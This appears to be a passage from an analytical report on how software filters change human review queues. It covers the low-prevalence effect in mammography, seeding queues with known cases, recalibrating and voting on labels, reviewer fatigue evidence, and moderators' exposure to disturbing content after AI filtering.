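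The original readings also represent screening poorly, because a quarter of the exams in the nine studies had cancer. In a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a threshold of 5 would leave a queue with about 1 cancer per 100 exams. The simulation applied the original readings to such a queue. If the low-prevalence effect operates there, radiologists would miss more cancers than the simulation implies.

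The area under the curve hides this risk because it depends on how radiologists rank the exams, not on where they set the cut-off for recalling a woman. They could apply a much stricter standard for recall without changing the area. The area also combines the cleared exams with those that radiologists read, so fewer false alarms can offset missed cancers.

Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the stable area supports the theory that radiologists also miss the cancers that software misses. Their data include examples, such as a cancer with a score of 1 or 2 that none of its six readers had recalled. But the overlap can't be assumed for other systems, since the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study had caught most of the cancers that the model cleared.

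Suppose radiologists catch 80% of cancers, and the filter clears 7% of them at random. If radiologists still catch 80% of the cancers left in the queue, the programme's sensitivity falls to 74%. To bring it back to 80%, they would have to catch 86% of those cancers, cutting their misses from 20% to 14%. A trial would need about 600 cancers in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 100,000 women in each arm, nearly twice as many as in each arm of MASAI.

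A smaller experiment could show the same radiologists the same cancers twice, once among the exams of the full stream and once among those the filter keeps, with the software's scores hidden. Even that would be slow, because the researchers would have to add the cancers gradually to keep the prevalence realistic.

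## Seeding queues with known cases

A programme can add cases with known answers, called seeded cases or seeds, to a review queue. Seeds can be used to measure reviewers, but they can also change how reviewers judge the real cases, because each seeded positive makes positives seem less rare.

The programme first collects cases with known answers, such as old mammograms with biopsy results, or generates them with software. It then scatters these seeds through the queue or groups them in short bursts. Reviewers usually know that the queue contains seeds but not which cases they are. After a reviewer answers, the system can reveal the correct answer for a seed, which it can't do for a real case. It must also keep the seeds out of the real results, so that nobody recalls a woman because of an old mammogram.

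Suppose a share s of the cases that reviewers see are seeds, and a share r of the seeds are positive. If the queue's own prevalence is q, reviewers experience a prevalence of

(1 − s)q + sr

The table applies this to the mammogram queue in the study by Bernstein and colleagues, where 2.2% of the exams had cancer.

| Prevalence reviewers experience | Seeds per 100 real cases, all positive | Seeds per 100 real cases, half positive |
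| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 9 | 20 |
| 25% | 30 | 91 |
| 50% | 96 | Impossible |

Adding enough known cases to reach 50% prevalence would nearly double the radiologists' reading. The filter had cut that reading by three quarters, and with the added cases the reduction would be only about half.

### Threat image projection

Airports routinely use seeds. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who flags it learns immediately that the threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to check on screeners. Under an EU rule, screeners whose hit rate on projected images falls below a minimum must retrain and pass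 a test before they return to work.

Public evidence that the system improves detection is thin. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite a comparison in which detection rose at airports that had adopted it relative to airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in staffing or training, and performance data from the system are classified.

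Projected images can also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 24% had a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle, and that 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags, so projecting onto bags more often would help.

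Screeners who recognise fakes will score well on seeds without being equally good at finding real weapons. At the airport in the study, they caught 88% of the projected threats. If they had recognised and caught every image with a fault or an implausible scenario, their hit rate on the remaining, realistic ones would be about 82%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the raters had just had an hour of instruction on what faults to look for, and when asked whether an image looked artificial, they said so for only 14%.

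### Remedies that failed, and bursts

In 2007 Wolfe's group ran seven experiments on ways to help people find rare targets in simulated luggage. Besides the penalties for haste described earlier, they tried having people search in pairs, which didn't help because when one searcher missed a target, the other usually did too. Adding a second, common target helped only if it was the same kind of object as the rare one. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

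Other groups have had similar trouble. Peltier and Becker, in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, used an eye-tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. In their first experiment, the hit rate rose from 65% to 75%. Variants of the method lowered it in the next two, from 66% to 53% and from 71% to 59%, and there was no effect in the fourth.

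The remedy from 2007 that worked best was to interrupt the search with bursts of common targets. In the design, as Chen and Howe (2016) describe it in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers trained on 300 bags, half of which contained a target, and then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. The researchers inserted ten extra blocks of 40 bags, in which half had a target and people learned whether each answer was right. Misses at 2% prevalence were then no more common than at 50%. But false alarms also rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts moved the criterion without making people better at recognising targets. They also added 40% to the work.

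That exchange is more worthwhile when the queue has a higher prevalence. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, and bursts lower c from 0.7 to 0. Misses fall from 38% to 16% of positives, and false alarms rise from 4% to 16% of negatives. Each extra positive found would come with about 100 extra false alarms in a stream with a prevalence of 0.5%, but only about 6 in a filtered queue at 8.3%. If a miss is as bad as 17 false alarms, as the Dutch radiologists' readings implied, bursts would be worthwhile in the filtered queue but not in the stream.

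Bursts have helped professionals too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave the 125 new screeners described earlier a final block with rare threats, right after a block in which half the bags contained a threat. The screeners performed better in the final block than in the first three, and their criterion was more liberal. Chen and Howe report that d′ also rose, as it did in the 2011 study of cytologists, which used bursts too. Practice may explain part of the screeners' improvement, because they had the most experience by the final block.

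Evidence conflicts on how often a programme would have to repeat the bursts. Chen and Howe cite search experiments in which the effect wore off within a few dozen trials. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, the effects of a block with feedback persisted even in people who returned a day or more later. The difference may be due to the task, because people judging moles without feedback have no clear sign that melanomas have become rare again, while people searching bags soon notice when guns have.

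### Scattered seeds

Seeds seem to work as well when scattered as when grouped. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays, and students got no feedback on these. Some students also got a burst of 50 extra displays in the middle, half of them with a T. Others got 50 extra displays scattered throughout, all with a T. Both groups got feedback on the extra displays, and both found more of the rare Ts in ordinary displays than they did without seeds, by about the same amount. Scattered seeds also never take a reviewer away from real cases for long, and they can be used to track performance through the day.

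In a second experiment, people searched for a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared among the seeds. When every seed was a T, people found more of the rare Ts but no more of the rare Os. Eye-tracking in a third experiment helps explain why. Seeds raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%. People looked at about the same number of objects before giving up, but they looked first at shapes that resembled the more common seed and were more likely to look at the target. Seeds that left out a rare kind of positive would therefore do little to help people find that kind.

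In the fourth experiment, some participants saw seeds that looked exactly like ordinary displays and got no feedback after answering. Even so, they found more of the letter that was common among the seeds, which suggests that seeds work mainly by changing how rare people think a target is. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people who never find out they missed a seed can't take it into account.

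False alarms did not rise in any of these experiments, but people almost never mistook another shape for a T, so there was little room for change. Chen and Howe used harder images in a simulation of breast screening and compared two ways of spending the same reading time. In the usual Australian procedure, two observers check every image and a reviewer settles disagreements. In the alternative, one observer checked each image, and the time saved was spent on catch trials, which are images that always contain a target. Adding about 70 catch trials for every 100 real images raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. Observers knew about the catch trials and their purpose, because Chen and Howe reasoned that a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

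In both experiments, catch trials made observers more willing to report a target, even though the observers knew the trials' purpose. The procedure with catch trials probably found more targets than double screening. When the target was a letter T, false alarms rose less than hits, and there was weak evidence of higher sensitivity (d′). When the target was a fuzzy disc that looked like a tumour, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

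The comparison was demanding, because catch trials had to make up for the loss of a second observer. If an observer alone finds 70% of targets and a reviewer confirms 80% of those, double screening finds 83%. With one observer and two reviewers who can each confirm a finding, the figure is 67%. Catch trials would have to raise individual detection considerably to close that gap. The study is therefore weak evidence against adding seeds to a queue that keeps all its readers. Only 13 observers, mostly students, took part in both conditions of each experiment. The result with tumour-like discs is more relevant to a filtered queue, where many negatives resemble positives.

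### Seeds in a labelling business

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested seeding on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, which runs the app.

Two thirds of the images were unlabelled cases, on which participants got no feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were seeds with feedback, and participants' scores on the seeds determined the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the seeds for two of the four groups and 50% for the other two, so overall prevalence was 20% or 30%. At each seed prevalence, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. Each group had 67 to 75 people.

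When 20% of the seeds were blasts, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. When 50% of the seeds were blasts, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two rates much closer, although the unlabelled images were the same. Seeds that match a low prevalence can therefore teach reviewers to miss positives. For a similar reason, *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking photo IDs, does not recommend feedback as a remedy.

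### Correcting the answers afterwards

Instead of changing reviewers' behaviour, a programme can correct their answers. If a reviewer gives a probability p, Epping and colleagues' formula replaces it with f(p), where

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The logarithms are of odds. β shifts every answer up or down, and α moves answers away from or towards 50%. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, the odds triple, so an answer of 30% becomes 56%. A computer can estimate α and β from the seeds because their true answers are known.

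Epping and colleagues fitted the formula to each person separately, and then to the average answers of groups of nine. The table shows the error rates on the unlabelled images when 20% of the seeds were blasts.

| Label | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person's uncorrected answer | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person's recalibrated answer | 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people's yes/no answers | 28% | Under 3% |
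| Average of nine recalibrated answers | About 55% | Under 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | 9% | About 3% |

Individual recalibration increased misses but cut total errors from between 15% and 20% to about 14%. A cell is labeled "blast" if its estimated probability of being one is above 50%. When only one cell in five is a blast, a well-calibrated probability for an ambiguous cell is often 30% or 40%, so the label is "not a blast". The formula made people more accurate overall by making them stricter about calling a cell a blast, which is the wrong direction if misses are the more serious error. Epping and colleagues add that individual corrections can be unstable because each person sees few seeds. Someone who judged 200 images, the minimum for inclusion, would have seen only about 13 seeds with blasts.

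Averaging the answers can then also make the estimate too low. Suppose three people judge a cell on independent evidence, and each correctly puts the probability at 40%. Since the base rate is 20%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.7. Their combined evidence justifies a probability of about 83%, but their average is still 40%. Real reviewers' evidence overlaps, so the right figure would be below 83% but still above the average. About three quarters of the images that Epping and colleagues' groups rated between 29% and 43% were blasts. Recalibrating the average moved many of these above 50%, which cut misses to 9% with only a small increase in false alarms.

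Even without recalibration, groups of nine who gave probabilities missed far fewer blasts than groups who answered yes or no, because a group vote counts a hesitant "no" the same as a certain one.

### When more votes make things worse

Many labelling companies take a majority vote, which works only if most people are right. If each reviewer independently misses a positive with probability m, a majority of three reviewers misses it with probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m). Voting therefore reduces misses when m is below 50% and increases them when m is above 50%. With seven reviewers, a miss rate of 40% falls to 29%, but a miss rate of 60% rises to 71%.

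Epping and colleagues found this pattern in older data from students who judged blood cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51% of them, and majority votes missed more as the number of voters rose from one to seven. When 25% or more were blasts, larger groups missed fewer.

The 50% rule applies to each case, not just to the average. Suppose reviewers have a 20% miss rate on half of the positives and a 60% miss rate on the other half. The average miss rate is 40%, but a majority vote of seven reviewers would still miss 37%, because voting nearly eliminates misses on the easy positives and makes them more common on the hard ones. Two-sided routing leaves fewer easy positives in the queue, so paying for more votes there may reduce misses very little.

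The labelling errors also affected image classifiers that Epping and colleagues trained on the different sets of labels. At 20% seed prevalence, the classifiers trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts. The results cover one task with two possible answers, and the contestants chose to take part, which may limit how far the results apply to salaried reviewers.

### How many seeds, and which ones

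A few seeds may provide much of the benefit. If the miss rate falls by a similar amount for each tenfold rise in prevalence, as it did among the 2005 volunteers, raising prevalence from 2.2% to 10% should lower it about as much as raising prevalence from 10% to 50%. The first increase takes 9 positive seeds per 100 real cases, and the second takes another 87. The first increase might lower the miss rate for mammograms by 6 to 9 percentage points, based on rates from breast screening and the 2005 volunteers. In a queue of 10,000 exams with 220 cancers, radiologists would then find 13 to 20 more cancers but would have to read about 870 seeds. Each one-point rise in the false-alarm rate would also mean recalling about 98 more healthy women.

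Using only positive seeds reaches a given prevalence with the least work, but it can show reviewers only their misses. Known negatives are also needed to show reviewers their false alarms, especially on a queue full of lookalikes. Epping and colleagues suggest using two sets of seeds. The feedback set would have whatever prevalence best counteracts reviewers' bias, and the measurement set would have the same prevalence as the real queue. Matching prevalence also matters for recalibration. If half of the seeds but only a fifth of the queue are positive, and reviewers answer the same way on both, a formula fitted to the seeds will overstate the odds that an item in the queue is positive fourfold.

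Programmes should probably not use false feedback to create the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which researchers told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty. Hits and false alarms both rose, as they do with bursts, but employees who discovered such a deception would have reason to distrust all later feedback.

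It is less clear whether a programme should put easy cases back into the queue. Easy positives could help after two-sided routing, which removes blatant violations. They would make violations seem more common and remind reviewers what a serious one looks like. The 2007 experiment with tools also suggests that a common target can help people find a rarer one of the same kind. But the seeds in Becker and colleagues' experiments drew attention to whatever resembled them, so blatant examples alone might lead reviewers to look for the wrong features. Reviewers would also score well on blatant examples even if they were poor at judging the cases the filter leaves.

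Easy negatives are harder to justify. They take time to read and lower the prevalence, which should make reviewers stricter, though a borderline comment may look worse beside harmless ones. The seeding experiments did not test either kind of easy seed in a queue where a filter had already removed the easy cases. A programme could easily test this by giving easy seeds to half of its reviewers and comparing both halves on the same hard seeds.

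## Fatigue and time pressure when every case is hard

Reviewers get through easy cases faster than hard ones, so a filter that clears the easy cases removes a larger share of the cases than of the work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) gives reading times from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German breast screening programme. Software tagged 56.7% of the exams as normal. Radiologists still read every exam, and those who used the software's viewer could see the tags. They spent a mean of 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others.

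Reading 100 exams takes 37 minutes for the normal ones and 48 minutes for the rest. A filter that cleared the normal exams would cut the number of exams by 57% but the reading time by only 43%, and the mean time per exam would rise from 51 to 67 seconds. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the normal exams unread would reduce workload by 56.7%, but they measured workload in exams, not minutes.

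PRAIM has no reading times for radiologists who worked without the software, and those who saw the tag may have read faster because of it. If radiologists without the tag took 50 seconds on each of the same exams, for example, clearing those exams would save 49% of the reading time.

### An unchanged quota

At 51 seconds per exam, a radiologist reads about 70 exams an hour. On the filtered queue, the same radiologist working with the same care would read 54. If the quota stays at 70, she has 51 seconds for each exam that used to take her 67, about a quarter less time.

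A manager can make the same mistake by cutting staff hours in proportion to the number of exams. At the PRAIM reading times, one reading of 1,000 exams takes 14.2 hours, and one reading of the 433 exams left by the filter takes 8.1 hours. A proportional cut would give the radiologists only 6.1 hours for those 433 exams, two hours too few. Setting the quota in expected minutes, based on how long cases with similar scores usually take, would avoid this.

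Reading is also a small part of the work in many jobs. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the saving for Norway's 16 breast centres, where two radiologists read each of about 247,000 screening exams in 2024. They allowed one minute per reading, although the measured mean was 41 seconds, and estimated that reading took 6.5 working years, or 9% of the radiologists' total work. If software replaced one of the two readers, the share would fall to 4.5%.

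More recalls could cancel that saving, because each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Based on the Norwegian figures, each extra percentage point in the recall rate adds about two working years, so a rise of 1.7 points would use up the 3.3 years saved. In the Córdoba trial, the recall rate rose by 1.3 points among women who had digital mammography.

### Monotony, depletion and haste

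People use "fatigue" for at least three different problems, and a queue of hard cases should affect them differently.

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during long, monotonous watching. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their detection dropped after half an hour.

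Decision fatigue is supposed to come from effort rather than monotony. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Weighing a hard case takes mental effort, which becomes more unpleasant the longer it continues. The person then gathers less information about the next case and relies more on what they already expected. A tired reviewer would therefore drift towards their usual answer, which is "negative" on most queues.

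A deadline can cause errors even in the first minute of a shift, because the reviewer has less time to gather evidence. In a simple model where every second adds the same amount of independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of time. Cutting 67 seconds to 51 would then lower a d′ of 2 to about 1.74, and a reviewer with a neutral cut-off would get 19% of cases wrong instead of 16%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experts can sometimes tell whether an image is abnormal after a quarter of a second, so radiologists might lose less accuracy than this.

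| Problem | What causes it | What should relieve it | Likely effect of a queue of hard cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of vigilance | Long, monotonous watching for rare signals | Variety, breaks, control over the pace | Milder |
| Decision fatigue | Many effortful decisions in a row | Rest, easier cases | Worse |
| Haste | Too little time per case | More time per case | Worse if the quota stays the same |

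Based on the reading times in PRAIM, filtering could make the work more concentrated. In the full stream, a radiologist reads about 30 of the slower exams an hour, usually one or two at a time, with quick normal ones between them. On the filtered queue, she would read 54 an hour with no quick ones between them, or 70 if the old quota still applied.

A more varied queue with more positives should be less monotonous. But under some theories, overload as well as boredom causes the vigilance decrement, so a hard queue might not reduce it. Disturbing material also causes emotional strain, which is separate from the three problems.

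### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after the judge's food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally depleted judges choose the easier decision, which is to refuse and leave things as they are. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for rulings in the prisoner's favour, and the written verdicts were about half as long.

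Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people who worked with the boards and learned that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. This could explain part of the fall in favorable rulings from 65% to nearly zero, but not all of it. Danziger and colleagues replied that the trend remained when they controlled for legal representation.

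Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve by keeping to a rough time limit for each session and not starting cases that would overrun it. Favourable rulings take longer, so fewer of them fit into the last minutes. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, only about 13% of the cases heard at that point would be favourable. The postponed long case then opens the next session, which raises the favourable rate there.

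The simulation doesn't show that the real judges behaved this way. It assumes a judge can roughly guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges had no details in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the drop shrank to roughly 15%, and the remaining drop came from how the original analysis discarded the last cases of each session. He also questions the size of the published drop, which is equivalent to nearly two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tried to replicate the mental depletion effect thought to cause it, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

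The order of cases in a review queue can create a false appearance of fatigue. If positives take longer to decide and reviewers leave long cases until after a break, the share of positives will fall before each break even if nobody is tired. To measure fatigue, a programme therefore has to set the order of the cases itself.

### Family doctors and triage nurses

Evidence from larger health care datasets is mixed. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian family doctors. They predicted that as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients often ask for and fewer preventive drugs, which take more explaining. For every 15 additional patients, the odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by about 21% for statins and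 25% for osteoporosis drugs. Opioid prescriptions did not change significantly, although the researchers had expected them to rise. They had also expected a rise in prescriptions for benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, but these fell, though this result did not replicate in a second sample.

Doctors did not see patients in random order, however. The models adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex, but not for why the patient had come. If people with sudden infections tend to get the last appointments and people with routine check-ups get the first, antibiotic prescriptions would rise and statin prescriptions would fall over the day even if doctors did not tire.

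Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid this problem. They analysed calls to a Swedish telephone service where nurses judge how urgently callers need care, and they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. Calls went to whichever nurse was free. Between 1 and 5 p.m., nurses near the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started, so both groups drew on the same pool of callers. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about 4.

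If decision fatigue were real, the more tired nurses should have chosen their own most common rating more often and rated calls as more urgent, but they did neither. The team also found no difference between calls just before and just after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. The design could reliably detect an effect half the size of an earlier estimate from an orthopaedic clinic.

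This is the strongest of the three studies because it compares similar cases and the researchers could not choose their analysis afterwards. It is less informative about fast review queues because the nurses took about 21 calls in a shift, had nearly five minutes between calls, and handled a mix of simple and difficult calls.

### Long batches of mammograms

Breast screening is much more like a review queue. In England, two readers usually read each batch of mammograms in the same order, so if readers get worse with time, both would be at their worst on the same women. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined more than 170,000 cases from one centre and found that readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

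A randomised trial across 46 English centres then tested a remedy, which was to give the second reader each batch in a different order, so that a woman near the end of one reader's batch would be near the start of the other's. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes batches of 30 to 50 women, which readers typically finished without a break at about two women a minute. The results, published in 2016 and covering more than a million women, showed no effect on cancer detection or recall. But a typical batch of 35 takes only 20 to 40 minutes, which may be too short for vigilance to fail.

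Many readers went through several batches in a row, and the 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used these longer stretches to follow 360 readers through up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The readers' recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the mean time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Sensitivity showed no detectable change. The recall rate and reading time fell whether the batches were read in forward or reverse order, which suggests that the later women were not simply easier to judge.

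Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the study's estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
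| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

The sensitivities are overestimates because the study counted only cancers that at least one of the two readers had flagged, but the trend is clear. The radiologists remained about as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and became stricter about what they flagged. Their median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th exam to 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that reading time accounted for only 17% of the fall in detected cancers.

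The English and Norwegian studies reach different conclusions about missed cancers, but their estimates are close. In Norway, the number of cancers flagged per 1,000 readings fell 10%, from 4.0 at the 10th exam to 3.6 at the 200th. The English estimate, compounded over the same number of exams, is a fall of about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%. The English data therefore do not rule out a loss like Norway's, and following Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' advice to let experts read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row carries some risk of missing more cancers.

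The risk of missing more cancers might be worth taking. At their 200th exam, Norwegian radiologists raised 15 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings than at their 10th and flagged 0.4 fewer cancers, so they avoided about 37 false alarms for each additional cancer they didn't flag. The Dutch radiologists read as if one missed cancer were as bad as 17 false alarms, so by their standard this is a good trade. However, a false alarm in the Norwegian data often led only to a discussion between colleagues, which is much less serious than recalling a woman.

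Backmann and colleagues suggest that readers who have just seen many negatives come to expect fewer positives. If that explains most of the drift, a filtered queue with more cancers should slow it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that time on task, like low prevalence, makes readers stop searching sooner and require more evidence before reporting a cancer. Neither study can separate the effect of time on task from the effect of seeing a long run of negatives.

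### Breaks and batch length

Little direct evidence supports official limits on continuous reading. English guidance for cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for baggage screeners call for one every 20 to 30 minutes. According to European guidelines from 2006, radiologists' performance in reading mammograms declines after 30 to 40 minutes. At 20 to 30 seconds per reading, this suggests a limit of about 120 exams per batch, which Backmann and colleagues describe as mainly expert opinion.

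A limit on batch size should depend on the mix of cases. At PRAIM's 67 seconds per exam, 120 exams from a filtered queue would take two and a quarter hours, and a reader would reach the 40-minute mark after about 36 exams. Based on PRAIM's reading times, a programme that kept its old batch size after installing a filter would make readers work almost a third longer without a break.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review the few experiments on breaks. In laboratory tasks, breaks usually reduce the vigilance decrement, whether or not people choose when to take them. At one airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and stop when they liked detected as many simulated threats as colleagues on the usual 20-minute sessions, and found the work more engaging. But performance declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate, so a fixed quota could undo the benefit of letting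 reviewers choose their breaks.

In breast screening, readers' recall rate rises after a break, and it rises more after a night's rest than after a short pause. A reader who took many long breaks would therefore recall more healthy women. Whether a programme wants this depends on whether its readers already recall too many women or too few.

Radiologists' performance has fallen more clearly on test sets with many positives. Backmann and colleagues cite a study in which sensitivity fell and specificity rose as readers worked through 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest CT scans, but not 27 to 50 mammograms. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that accuracy tended to worsen when readers read more than 50 breast MRI scans in one batch. Its comparison with mammography suggests that scans with more images may tire readers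 sooner. If so, a filtered queue should have shorter batches than the unfiltered stream, though readers may behave differently in a test than at work.

### Queues of only hard cases

None of these field studies followed reviewers through a long queue with the easy cases filtered out. The English and Norwegian radiologists read ordinary screening exams, most of them easy. The volunteers who sorted deferred galaxy images did not get worse over time, but they worked only one short session and never saw the most ambiguous images.

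Some radiologists in PRAIM made such a queue by first reading all the exams tagged normal in the software's viewer, which could list them one after another, and then switching to their usual program for the others. Cancer was still rare in the remaining exams, at 1.4%, but the quickest cases were gone. Eisemann and colleagues treated this habit as a bias to correct for and could not time readings in the usual program, so the study doesn't show whether these radiologists slowed down or made more mistakes as they went on.

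Mixing easy cases back in is another untested remedy. Based on the reading times in PRAIM, adding one normal exam after every five harder ones would add about seven minutes to each hour of hard reading. A programme could instead use those seven minutes for a break, which, unlike adding normal exams, would not lower the prevalence in the queue.

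## Concentrated exposure to disturbing material

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules, and some of this material, such as depictions of violence or child sexual abuse, can distress them. A filter that clears harmless posts can expose each moderator to far more disturbing material, even when the workforce as a whole sees less of it.

Suppose a million items reach a platform's moderation system each day, 2% of them are disturbing, and each moderator reviews 500 items a day.

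| What the software does | Items left for people | Disturbing items among them | Moderators needed | Disturbing items per moderator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Clears 950,000 harmless items | 50,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Clears 965,000 harmless items and removes 10,000 disturbing ones | 25,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Clears 931,000 harmless items and removes 19,000 disturbing ones | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

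Suppose a platform receives a million items a day, 2% of them disturbing, and each moderator reviews 500. If software clears 950,000 harmless items, the disturbing share of the queue rises from 2% to 40%, and each moderator sees 200 disturbing items a day instead of 10. If the software also removes half of the remaining items, including half of the disturbing ones, the workforce as a whole sees half as many disturbing items. Each moderator still sees 200, because the platform needs only 50 moderators instead of 100.

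Total harm depends on how a person's symptoms grow with exposure. If symptoms were proportional to the number of disturbing items seen, filtering out harmless posts would leave the total unchanged but spread it across 100 people instead of 2,000. If 200 items a day did only four times as much harm as 10, the total would fall by 80%. If people could cope with 10 a day indefinitely but not with 200, the filter would cause harm where there had been none.

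Software can also protect moderators by removing clear violations itself, as in the last row of the table. This leaves them with ambiguous items, such as coded insults or threats that may be jokes. These are often milder, but TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs moderators, reports that "less severe" content still affected the well-being and productivity of its staff in the United States and the Philippines. It defines this as content that poses no immediate explicit harm. The study was qualitative and the company studied its own employees, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect. An item can also be both ambiguous and horrifying. For example, a moderator may have to decide whether a video of a killing is news or propaganda.

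### How platforms divide the work

Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that over the next few years software would take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content" and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, like drug sales and scams. People would keep the most complex and consequential decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The change should spare moderators a lot of routine exposure. But reports to law enforcement presumably involve some of the worst material, and Meta does not say how much of it each remaining reviewer would see.

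Meta says it will switch to the new systems only where they consistently beat its current methods. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The company later claimed that, on average, they made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that these averages come from internal tests that nobody outside Meta has verified.

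According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report, language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review in 2025, and Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*, which draws on Bloomberg, quotes an earlier Meta claim that AI handled about 90% of all moderation work. That claim is compatible with the 2025 figure if it also counts cases that never went to people.

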